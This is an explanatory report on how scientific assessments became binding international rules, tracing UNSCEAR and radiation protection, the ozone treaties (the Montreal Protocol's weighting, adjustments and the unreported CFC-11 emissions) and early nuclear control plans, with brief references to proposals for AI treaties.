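# How scientific consensus became binding international rules, and what is proposed for AI

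## How scientific agreement becomes a binding international rule

International rules on dangerous technologies and pollutants often begin with scientists. Researchers find a hazard, governments ask experts how serious it is, and some years later states may accept duties under international law, such as stopping production of a chemical, reporting their stocks of a material, or letting inspectors into a factory. The speed varies widely. The first paper warning that industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer appeared in 1974, and governments agreed on binding limits in 1987. Governments set up an expert panel on climate change in 1988, but a state that misses its emissions target still faces no penalty.

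Both problems had plenty of science, so a lack of it doesn't explain the difference. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who call shared scientific understanding a "precondition for progress" on climate and biodiversity. Even when that precondition is met, most of the work may remain, and it depends on what governments, standards bodies, inspectors and courts do once the scientists have reported.

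### The steps from warning to enforcement

Seven steps recur, in some form, across the histories of ozone, nuclear material, nuclear tests, biological and chemical weapons, climate, aviation and finance.

| Step | Who acts | What it produces | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Expert panels, usually with a mandate from governments | A periodic report on the state of knowledge about a risk | Secrecy, lack of money, governments that reject the findings |
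| Shared standards | Scientific and technical bodies | Common units, test methods and limits | Knowledge too thin to measure the danger; rival standards |
| Political commitment | Heads of government and ministers | A declaration or voluntary pledge | Rivalry between states, industry opposition, a change of government |
| Binding treaty | Negotiators, then each state under its own constitution | Duties under international law | Too few ratifications; important states stay out |
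| Reporting | Each state, to a treaty secretariat or agency | Regular accounts of stocks, production or emissions | Late, missing or false reports |
| Audit or inspection | People independent of the party they examine | A finding on whether the party meets the standard | Refusal of access, trade or military secrets, auditors who depend on the audited |
| Enforcement | Other member states, a treaty body or the UN Security Council | Loss of trade, loss of rights, or referral to a higher body | A veto, or reluctance to punish a powerful state |

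A state can walk away without breaking any law until the treaty step. Once a treaty binds it, others need a way to tell whether it is complying. Reporting and inspection are both part of verification, which means gathering and checking evidence that a state is keeping an agreement. Enforcement is what happens after a state is found to have broken it. For AI treaties, Scholefield and colleagues use five similar processes: building scientific consensus, standardisation, auditing, verification and incentivisation. Incentivisation has no row in the table because a reason to join or comply can matter at any point.

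The sequence is only an aid to reading the cases, because real regimes skip steps and take them out of order. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons, for example, has no inspectors. *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation* (Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager, 2025) recounts how radiation protection had standards decades before it had an international assessment. A voluntary international committee of scientists and physicians, the forerunner of today's International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), first met in 1928. In 1936 the US National Bureau of Standards published a "tolerance dose" for workers of 0.1 roentgen (a unit of radiation exposure) a day. The United Nations did not create a body to assess the effects of radiation until 1955.

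A standard set before a good assessment can measure the wrong thing. The first dose standards covered only radiation that reached the body from outside. Women who painted watch dials with radium swallowed some of it when they pointed their brushes with their lips, and many of them developed decay of the jaw and later fatal bone cancer.

### How a state comes to be bound

A treaty, in the sense of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is a written agreement between states under international law, and the states must intend it to create rights and duties. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the same basic rules apply whether the document is called a treaty, convention, agreement, charter or protocol. Governments often call a document a "declaration" to signal that they are stating an aspiration and accepting no duty, as they did at Rio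 in 1992. But the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between Britain and China is a treaty, so whether a declaration is binding depends on what the parties intended.

A treaty usually becomes binding on a state in several steps. Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes the wording but binds nobody. At an international conference, adoption by default requires a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting. Governments then sign. For most large treaties, signing shows that a state intends to join, and the state should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose, but the duties in the text do not yet apply to it. A state takes on those duties by consenting to be bound, usually through ratification, a formal act that in many countries requires a vote in parliament. DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, lists other acts with the same result: acceptance, approval, accession, and "definitive"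 signature, which needs no ratification. Accession is the route for a state that never signed.

The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) explains that a treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, usually a set time after a fixed number of states have ratified or acceded to it, and that it then binds only the states that have consented. An agreed text can therefore fail because too few states ratify it, or because it takes effect without the states whose conduct matters most. As an example of the first, the UN guide lists a 1986 convention on treaties with international organisations as still not in force, while the 1969 convention on treaties between states has been in force since 1980.

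Lawyers call binding rules hard law, and voluntary resolutions, recommendations, codes of conduct and standards soft law. Governments can agree on soft law more quickly because it does not need ratification, but they may drop it when it becomes expensive. Soft law can also become binding. A voluntary technical standard becomes compulsory when a law or treaty requires people to follow it. The provisions of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which states did not originally intend to be binding, have since become binding as customary law, the rules that develop from what states do and accept as obligatory.

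Several of the cases involve a framework convention, a legal form between a vague pledge and a detailed treaty. It sets aims and institutions first and leaves specific duties, such as limits or timetables, to later protocols under the convention. The standard example is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which was followed by the 1987 Montreal Protocol. This form lets governments start before they agree on numbers, or before scientists can supply them. According to the UN guide, it also makes treaty-making simpler and faster.

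Separating the protocols from the convention also lets a state join the convention and attend its meetings without accepting any of the limits, because each protocol needs its own ratifications. Scholefield and colleagues report that José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas propose a remedy for a possible convention on AI. The convention itself would list the intended protocols, with dates for negotiating them, and the means of verification would be settled at the start. Such deadlines put pressure on negotiators but cannot make them agree.

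### Four kinds of consensus

"There is a scientific consensus" can mean that experts agree on whether a danger exists, how large it is, what to study next, or what governments should do. Experts can easily agree on one of these questions and disagree on another. The United Nations debate in late 1955 on fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear weapons tests, involved all four.

No delegation disputed that radiation could harm people, but delegations disagreed about how much harm the nuclear tests were doing. In the debate recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 777th Meeting* (1955), Sir Percy Spender of Australia said that reactors and weapons had only slightly raised the total radiation people received. For comparison, a person at sea level absorbed about 1.5 roentgens from cosmic rays over thirty years, and a person at a few thousand feet absorbed twice that. He saw no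 apparent cause for alarm, but added that doctors and geneticists disagreed about the level at which genetic damage would begin. V. K. Krishna Menon of India replied two days later, in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955). He argued that humans had adapted to the natural level of radiation, that the danger lay in an increase above it, and that there was no safe threshold for mutations.

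The delegations were nearly unanimous in supporting research. They argued about the membership and terms of a proposed scientific committee, but hardly at all about whether to have one. They were far apart on what action to take. Poland's delegate said research was worthwhile but not enough without international measures, starting with an agreement to stop the tests. Britain's delegate, Sir Pierson Dixon, said weapons had no place in the discussion and that radiation's effects on the human body were equally important whatever its source. The Soviet delegate replied that radiation from bombs and radiation from peaceful uses were as different as a hurricane and a fan, and he wanted the Assembly to take a position on the public demand for an end to the explosions.

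Agreement on research is the easiest of the four to reach because it commits nobody to a conclusion. In June 1955 President Eisenhower approved an official finding that a moratorium on hydrogen-bomb tests would not serve the United States except as part of a wider disarmament agreement, and that same month his government proposed the UN study. Governments that wanted the tests to end could vote for the text in the hope of getting evidence, while those that wanted them to continue could vote for it and at least gain time.

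Agreement among experts on what to do carries much less weight with governments than agreement on the facts, since the choice depends on who pays. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes an international assessment of agricultural science that ran from 2005 to 2008 and involved more than 400 experts. Their reports criticised industrial agriculture and advocated farming on ecological principles, and the United States, Canada and Australia, among others, rejected the final assessment. The paper attributes this to economic interests and entrenched policy, which is plausible. Such opposition is also to be expected when a panel moves from describing a problem to choosing the remedy.

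### Why assessors are usually kept apart from regulators

The 1955 debate led to the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), and later panels have borrowed from its design. The UN General Assembly adopted its founding resolution, *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955), without a vote on 3 December 1955. UNSCEAR may assess the levels and effects of radiation, but it may not weigh the benefits of nuclear technology or deal with protection, which the UN Information Service's *United Nations Scientific Body still Tracks Radiation 50 Years on* (2006) describes as the responsibility of other international bodies.

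The committee could have had a wider mandate. In March 1955, the Federation of American Scientists reported on its proposal for a UN commission that would establish an agreed danger threshold and recommend how to stay below it (FAS 1955). The Soviet Union wanted the committee to cover protection and medical treatment too. The United States insisted on a body in which "neither economic, political nor social questions would be dealt with", and it largely prevailed.

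Other institutions took up the work that UNSCEAR could not do. *Radiological protection revisited* describes how the work is divided. UNSCEAR reports on exposure and risk, the ICRP combines those findings with ethical and practical considerations to design a system of protection, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-related nuclear body, is among the organisations that write the standards. In 1946 the American committee on radiation protection replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "permissible dose", which Lindee and colleagues read as a tacit admission that no level of exposure could be certified as safe. If no dose is safe, physics and biology can estimate how many people a given dose will harm, but somebody else has to decide how many are acceptable, which is why it makes sense to separate the ICRP's work from UNSCEAR's.

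A scientific assessor is also easier to believe when it has no programme to defend. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission both built nuclear weapons and vouched for their safety. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, declared in 1954 that fallout from one very large test was "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way". Scientists, some of whom had worked closely with the commission, began to challenge its authority. Governments also find it easier to tolerate an assessor that has no power to regulate, because accepting its findings does not mean accepting a duty. Velasco and colleagues go further and hold that separating assessment from these other roles "consistently enhances credibility", but they compare only a handful of panels that differ in many other ways, so "consistently" is a strong word.

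The drawback is that UNSCEAR depends on others to act on its findings and cannot set out policy options, even when governments want them. It is also still tied to governments, despite its separation from regulators. In the UN General Assembly's *550th Plenary Meeting* (1955), the American delegate insisted that the committee would be a governmental body because governments, not the UN, would choose the scientists on it. He therefore opposed having the UN pay their travel and living expenses, an estimated $43,000. The committee began with 15 member states, after Latin American delegations had pressed for more seats than the 11 in the original draft. It now has 31, so most countries are still not members.

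The IAEA reported that Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, called UNSCEAR's reports "impartial, dispassionate and scientific" in a message for the committee's fiftieth anniversary. Lindee and colleagues call that praise hyperbolic. They argue that geopolitical and industrial agendas shaped the procedures for judging radiation risk, that the people exposed usually had little or no say, and that nuclear powers often classified the information critics needed. Their argument covers radiation protection as a whole, with the IAEA at its centre. It is a stronger challenge to the idea that the expert system is neutral than to any particular UNSCEAR estimate.

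Funding and appointments have caused more ordinary problems. UNSCEAR relies on outside consultants to review the scientific literature. Its budget for their fees and travel fell from $180,000 to $52,000 in about ten years, then halved for 2002–03, according to Physics Today's *Radiation assessment at risk*. "We can't run on that," said its scientific secretary, Norman Gentner. In 2018 the committee asked the UN's internal oversight office to examine the process for recruiting its scientific secretary, and whether the UN Environment Programme, which houses the secretariat, was the right body to serve the committee.

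## Ozone depletion

The governments that drew up the ozone treaties kept their scientists separate from their regulators, as UNSCEAR's founders had. But they also required themselves to commission expert assessments on a fixed schedule and created a quick way to tighten the limits afterwards.

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators from the 1930s, and later in spray cans and insulating foam and as solvents for cleaning electronics. Industry liked CFCs because they do not burn and hardly react with anything, but this stability also lets them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere.

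### From a hypothesis to a framework

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a short paper in *Nature*. They had looked for a process that removes CFCs from the lower atmosphere and found none that mattered. The gases would therefore drift upward for decades until strong ultraviolet light broke them apart and released chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

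Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react with ozone again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. This was a prediction from laboratory chemistry, and nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone.

Some governments acted on the prediction anyway, beginning with spray cans. From 1978 the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway moved to ban CFCs in most aerosols, for which cheap hydrocarbon propellants already existed. In 1980 the European Community took milder measures, capping its capacity to produce the two main CFCs and cutting their use in aerosols by 30 percent.

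The US National Academy of Sciences then lowered its estimate of the eventual loss of ozone, from around 16 percent in 1979 to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. Scientists broadly agreed that CFCs could deplete ozone, but their estimates of the loss changed with each revision of the chemistry. Public interest faded, and growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and solvents offset the reduction in aerosols.

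Negotiators under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) could not agree on controls. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted all countries to ban CFC aerosols, while the European Community wanted them to cap production capacity. Each side proposed a rule that it already met and that would cost the other side more.

The Vienna Convention, adopted on 22 March 1985, therefore contained no limits. Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* obliges parties to take "appropriate measures", and other articles cover research, observation and information exchange. The conference also passed a resolution asking UNEP to keep working towards a protocol on CFCs, for adoption in 1987 if possible. That resolution probably mattered more than anything in the convention, which did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after governments had adopted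 the protocol under it.

### Binding cuts before the hole had an explanation

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that the ozone above their station at Halley Bay was dropping sharply every spring. The October average had fallen from around 300 Dobson units (the standard measure of the ozone overhead) in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984, a decline unlike anything models had predicted.

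Farman and his colleagues suspected that chlorine was the cause but could not demonstrate it. Over the next two years, researchers published three kinds of explanation. One group proposed that chlorine from CFCs became far more destructive on the surfaces of polar ice clouds. Another blamed nitrogen compounds that the solar cycle had produced, and a third thought changing winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below.

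Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still investigating the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. That day, a NASA research aircraft flying from southern Chile into the hole recorded ozone falling sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose. The expedition's scientists released preliminary findings about two weeks later and published the full analysis in 1989. The US Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to none on 14 March 1988. The next day, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international review led by NASA, announced that the evidence strongly indicated man-made chlorine as the main cause of the hole, and that ozone over the populated northern mid-latitudes had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969.

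The preamble of the *Montreal Protocol* refers to "precautionary measures" that countries had already taken nationally and regionally, but the treaty does not mention the Antarctic ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* that delegates left the hole out of the talks because nobody could yet explain it. They relied instead on a 1985 international assessment by about 150 scientists, who had concluded that if emissions continued at the 1980 rate, the global ozone layer might thin by about 9 percent in the second half of the 21st century.

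Governments had some scientific agreement to act on when they negotiated the Montreal Protocol. Experts agreed on how CFCs could destroy ozone and that CFC concentrations were rising, but they had no proof that CFCs had already done harm. Although delegates left the ozone hole off the agenda, it almost certainly helped keep ministers and newspapers interested. The protocol became binding on 1 January 1989, when the cause of the hole was no longer in serious doubt.

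### What the parties agreed in 1987, and how they count it

The 1987 protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Industrialised countries had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 20 percent below that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent below from mid-1998. Developing countries with low consumption per person received ten extra years. The protocol could enter into force only after at least eleven states, together accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

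The limits apply to a weighted total, because some of the chemicals destroy much more ozone than others. Each has an ozone-depleting potential, the damage a given mass does compared with the same mass of CFC-11. Under the formula in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3*, a country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by this weight and adds up the results within each group:

calculated production = sum of (tonnes produced × weight)

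consumption = production + imports − exports

Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11, weighted 1.0, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, weighted 0.8. Its calculated production is 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140. A 50% cut lowers its limit to 70. It could meet that limit by making 70 tonnes of CFC-11 and no CFC-113, or by keeping all 50 tonnes of CFC-113, which count as 40, and making only 30 tonnes of CFC-11. Governments could therefore let industry find the cheapest cuts, and negotiators did not have to set a separate timetable for each CFC. Halons form a separate group, so a country cannot make extra cuts to CFCs in place of cuts to halons.

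The parties to the Montreal Protocol track how much of the ozone-depleting chemicals a few dozen plants make and how much crosses borders. This is much easier than measuring leaks from millions of refrigerators and foam cushions. Each party reports its annual figures to the Ozone Secretariat within nine months of the end of the year.

### How the parties tighten the limits

Article 6 of the protocol requires the parties to review the control measures at least every four years, beginning in 1990, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. Three panels now cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technology panel includes engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals, and it advises on where their use can end and how soon. Its mandate is therefore much closer to policy than UNSCEAR's, although governments still make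 the decisions.

NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, published a timetable for the 2026 science assessment that gives an idea of the work involved. Authors had to submit their second drafts by 31 January, outside reviewers read them in late April, and the panel met in Geneva from 20 to 24 July to go through the executive summary. The summary was due in September and the full report on 31 December.

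The parties can then act on an assessment in two ways. To add a new chemical, they adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. To tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty, they make an adjustment, which Article 2(9) of the amended *Montreal Protocol* lets them do "based on the assessments". They must first try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialised parties voting. Six months after formal notice, the adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, without further ratification. A government that cannot accept the result has to leave the protocol.

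The timetable for CFCs in industrialised countries shortened quickly under this rule.

| Meeting | Largest permitted share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from mid-1989; 80% from mid-1993; 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 80% from 1993; 50% from 1995; 15% from 1997; zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994; zero from 1996, with exemptions for essential uses |

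Developing countries had to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs in 1999 and end both by 2010. The parties can also adjust the weight assigned to each chemical. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the weight for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6.

The parties have also amended the protocol five times. The London Amendment of 1990 added more CFCs and two solvents, and the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 added methyl bromide and HCFCs, which are substitutes that do less damage to the ozone layer. Amendments in 1997 and 1999 dealt mainly with licensing, trade and HCFC production. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the 2022 assessment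 projected that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. By January 2026, 172 countries had ratified it.

### Reasons to join and to comply

A state outside the protocol could have gone on making CFCs and taken over the market. The negotiators tried to prevent this with trade rules. From 1990, parties could not import the controlled chemicals from non-parties. From 1993, exports to non-parties no longer reduced a country's calculated consumption. The country in the example above would count 110 of its 140 weighted tonnes as consumption if it sold 30 to another party, but all 140 if it sold the 30 to a non-party. Later amendments banned exports to non-parties. The parties also restricted imports from non-parties of goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-parties that could show they were keeping the protocol's limits were exempt from these rules.

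Threats to trade were unlikely to be enough to bring in China and India, which had large home markets and could fairly complain that richer countries had caused the problem. In London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund. Industrialised countries pay into the fund, which covers the agreed extra cost when a developing country converts a factory or closes a production line. An executive committee with equal numbers from both groups decides which projects to fund. The first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

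The fund still operates. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, the Ozone Secretariat reported. Only $360 million of that is new, and the rest is unspent money from earlier periods.

A country that misses a limit comes before an Implementation Committee of ten parties. Another party, the secretariat, or the country itself can raise the case, and several countries have reported themselves. The committee looks into the causes and recommends a response, and the full meeting of the parties makes the decision. The meeting may offer help, issue a caution, or suspend treaty rights, including rights to trade.

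In 1995, Russia told the other parties that it would miss the 1996 deadline. They asked for a detailed phase-out plan, restricted Russian exports of the chemicals and made international funding depend on progress. Foreign donors later helped pay to close the factories, and Russia ended CFC production in 2000, nearly five years late. The procedure works well for a government that admits a problem and wants help, but it had little effect on the one large violation that no government had reported. It also depends on governments appointing members to its committee. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that the parties needed an extraordinary meeting that month to settle who would sit on the committee.

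### Did cheap substitutes do the work?

People who doubt that the ozone treaty holds lessons for other problems often say that it was easy because industry had cheap replacements ready. Their main example is DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs.

In the mid-1970s DuPont promised to stop producing CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. It began researching substitutes but cut the work back around 1980, when regulation looked less likely. In 1986 the company said it could have alternatives in about five years if there was a market for them. That September an alliance of American producers and users, including DuPont, supported international limits on the growth of CFC production. They feared that Congress would otherwise impose stricter rules on American firms alone.

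DuPont still resisted deep cuts. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The Ozone Trends Panel reported eleven days later. On 24 March the company announced that it would phase out CFC production completely.

Aerosol manufacturers had cheap substitutes for CFCs, and governments banned CFCs in aerosols first. Refrigeration had no cheap substitute in 1987. The leading candidate, HFC-134a, did not reach commercial production until about 1990. Producers expected it to cost several times as much as the CFC it replaced, and equipment makers had to develop new lubricants and redesign compressors. Electronics manufacturers had considered CFC-113 very hard to replace for cleaning circuit boards. Once they knew that supplies would end, they found that water-based cleaners worked, or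 that a changed soldering process made cleaning unnecessary, and many of them saved money.

Cheap substitutes explain much of why the phase-out went so fast after 1990, but much less of why governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Firms developed many of the substitutes because the protocol's limits created a market for them. In the United States, a tax on CFCs from 1990 raised their price and helped the substitutes compete.

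A stronger version of the sceptics' argument is that CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, and a few large chemical companies could expect to earn more from patented replacements if a treaty closed the old market to everyone. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe made roughly this case about DuPont in 1997. It is a persuasive account of the company's conduct after March 1988, but it is hard to reconcile with the letter to the senators, unless the letter was a bargaining move.

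Governments also had self-interested reasons to support the protocol. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that it would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring long-run benefits of some $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, the estimated benefit was $1.4 trillion. These estimates depend on debatable values for lives saved far in the future, but even a tenth of the estimated benefit would have far exceeded the cost to the United States, the treaty's most powerful supporter.

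### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Production of CFC-11 for ordinary uses was due to end everywhere by 2010, and the parties reported annually that it was close to zero. Scientists expected emissions to decline slowly because old foam and equipment would keep leaking for decades.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent. Their measurements at remote stations around the world showed that the gas's concentration was still falling, but since 2012 only about half as fast as in the previous decade. They calculated the emissions from these measurements and the rate at which the atmosphere destroys the gas. Leaks from old products could hardly account for the increase, so new production was the most likely explanation. Readings from Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern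 Asia.

Scientists narrowed the search using two stations downwind of China, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) compared the spikes in CFC-11 at these stations with models of the winds that had carried the air there. They found that emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest with confidence, because large parts of the world have no station close enough. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had contacted Chinese foam makers and reported in July 2018 that 18 companies in ten provinces had confirmed using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

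China's government disputed the scale of the problem but inspected factories, shut illegal plants and tightened its monitoring. Montzka and his colleagues found that global CFC-11 emissions then fell quickly, by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China had also returned to about their earlier level. Some of the illegal CFC-11 remains in the foam of buildings and appliances and will leak out for years.

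None of this appeared in the national reports. A government can report only the production it knows about and is willing to admit. Illegal workshops don't report theirs, and the protocol has no inspectors to check for it. Scientists discovered the violation because they kept taking measurements that no party controlled, but it still took about five years. Their results were enough to start a police operation in China, without any formal finding that the country had broken the treaty.

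A similar gap now exists for HFC-23, a by-product of making other refrigerants that traps 14,800 times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, has reported that countries' declared emissions are lower than the amounts scientists infer from measurements of the air. The parties argued over such discrepancies again in 2025. At the November 2026 meeting, they encouraged one another to share data voluntarily and asked the science panel for more analysis. They also discussed new monitoring stations for poorly covered regions, especially in the global South, but could not agree on terms for the host countries and took no decision. The existing network is shrinking, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete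 News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### Recovery so far

If current policies hold, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These projections are from the 2022 assessment, as cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Recovery is slow because CFCs last for decades. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. The executive summary of the next assessment has been released, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

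The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) reported that the ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons on 29 September, compared with an average yearly maximum of 50.1 million tons in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. The hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

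An exemption in the protocol poses a more lasting threat. Countries do not have to count ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals such as plastics. Negotiators accepted this because they assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical figure at 3.6 percent, and feedstock production is growing. The paper projects that if that share keeps escaping, the ozone layer over the mid-latitudes will recover about seven years (range six to eleven) later than it otherwise would.

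## Nuclear safeguards

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 convinced governments within days that atomic bombs were dangerous, whereas chemists spent years revising their estimates of ozone loss. Even so, the treaty that obliges most states to admit nuclear inspectors did not enter into force until 1970, and governments left a large gap in the inspectors' powers until 1997. They disagreed about who should give up what first, and about whether anyone could catch a state that cheated.

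### Two American plans and a Soviet one

In June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, wrote to the Secretary of War about the consequences of the atomic bomb. Their committee was chaired by the physicist James Franck. The Franck Report (1945) warned that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

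The scientists wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, because they thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. They also sketched two ways to control the material. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for a bomb, but this would also rule out nuclear power. Or it could allow unlimited production and keep "exact bookkeeping on the fate of each pound of uranium mined". But they saw that a state could then openly build up a large stock and break away from the agreement. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, according to the Nuclear Museum, but it did not change the decision to bomb Japan. Inspectors today use a version of the bookkeeping, which has the same weakness.

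Early in 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants, including Robert Oppenheimer, for a plan for the international control of atomic energy. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), they unanimously rejected a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, which most people then expected. Many of the steps for turning ore into a bomb are also used to produce fuel for a power station, so an inspector cannot tell a plant's purpose by looking at it.

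The Acheson-Lilienthal report estimated that a single uranium enrichment plant of the kind then in use would need 300 inspectors. They would have to know as much as the operators and watch people as well as meters. The report's consultants doubted that good scientists would take such a job, and called the motive it offered "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They also thought that constantly questioning a nation's good faith would feed the suspicion that drives states to cheat.

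The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own or manage everything dangerous, including uranium mines and the plants that make bomb material. Nations would keep only the safe activities. Inspectors would not have to judge intentions, because any mine or enrichment plant outside the authority would itself be a violation. According to a history from Y-12, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, the IAEA now relies on the methods the consultants rejected.

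The plan would have taken effect in stages, starting with raw materials and ending with explosives, and the United States could have kept making bombs for part of that time. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its mines to foreigners while the United States still held the only atomic weapons.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen delegate, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. According to OSTI's *International Control*, his one major change was to add enforcement, which the consultants had left out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. In the speech that launched *The Baruch Plan*, he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and he wanted no country to be able to veto that punishment in the Security Council. Delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International: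 Faces to the Sun*.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days later. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out controls. The commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

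Historians and political scientists still disagree about why the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, describes two main accounts. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The two accounts are compatible, and the order of the steps may have been enough by itself to defeat the plan, because each government was asking the other to take the larger risk first. The veto clause probably mattered less than its fame suggests, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and it is hard to see what wording would have persuaded him to stop.

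### A smaller bargain

By the end of 1953 Britain and the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, and the two superpowers had moved on to thermonuclear weapons. On 8 December President Eisenhower offered the UN General Assembly a much more modest scheme, Atoms for Peace. Governments would give part of their uranium to an international agency (the future IAEA), which would share it out for electricity, medicine and farming. No country would have to give up its mines or weapons. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that power reactors also make plutonium, so the plan could spread the material for bombs. He was right, and the IAEA has since devoted much of its work to that problem.

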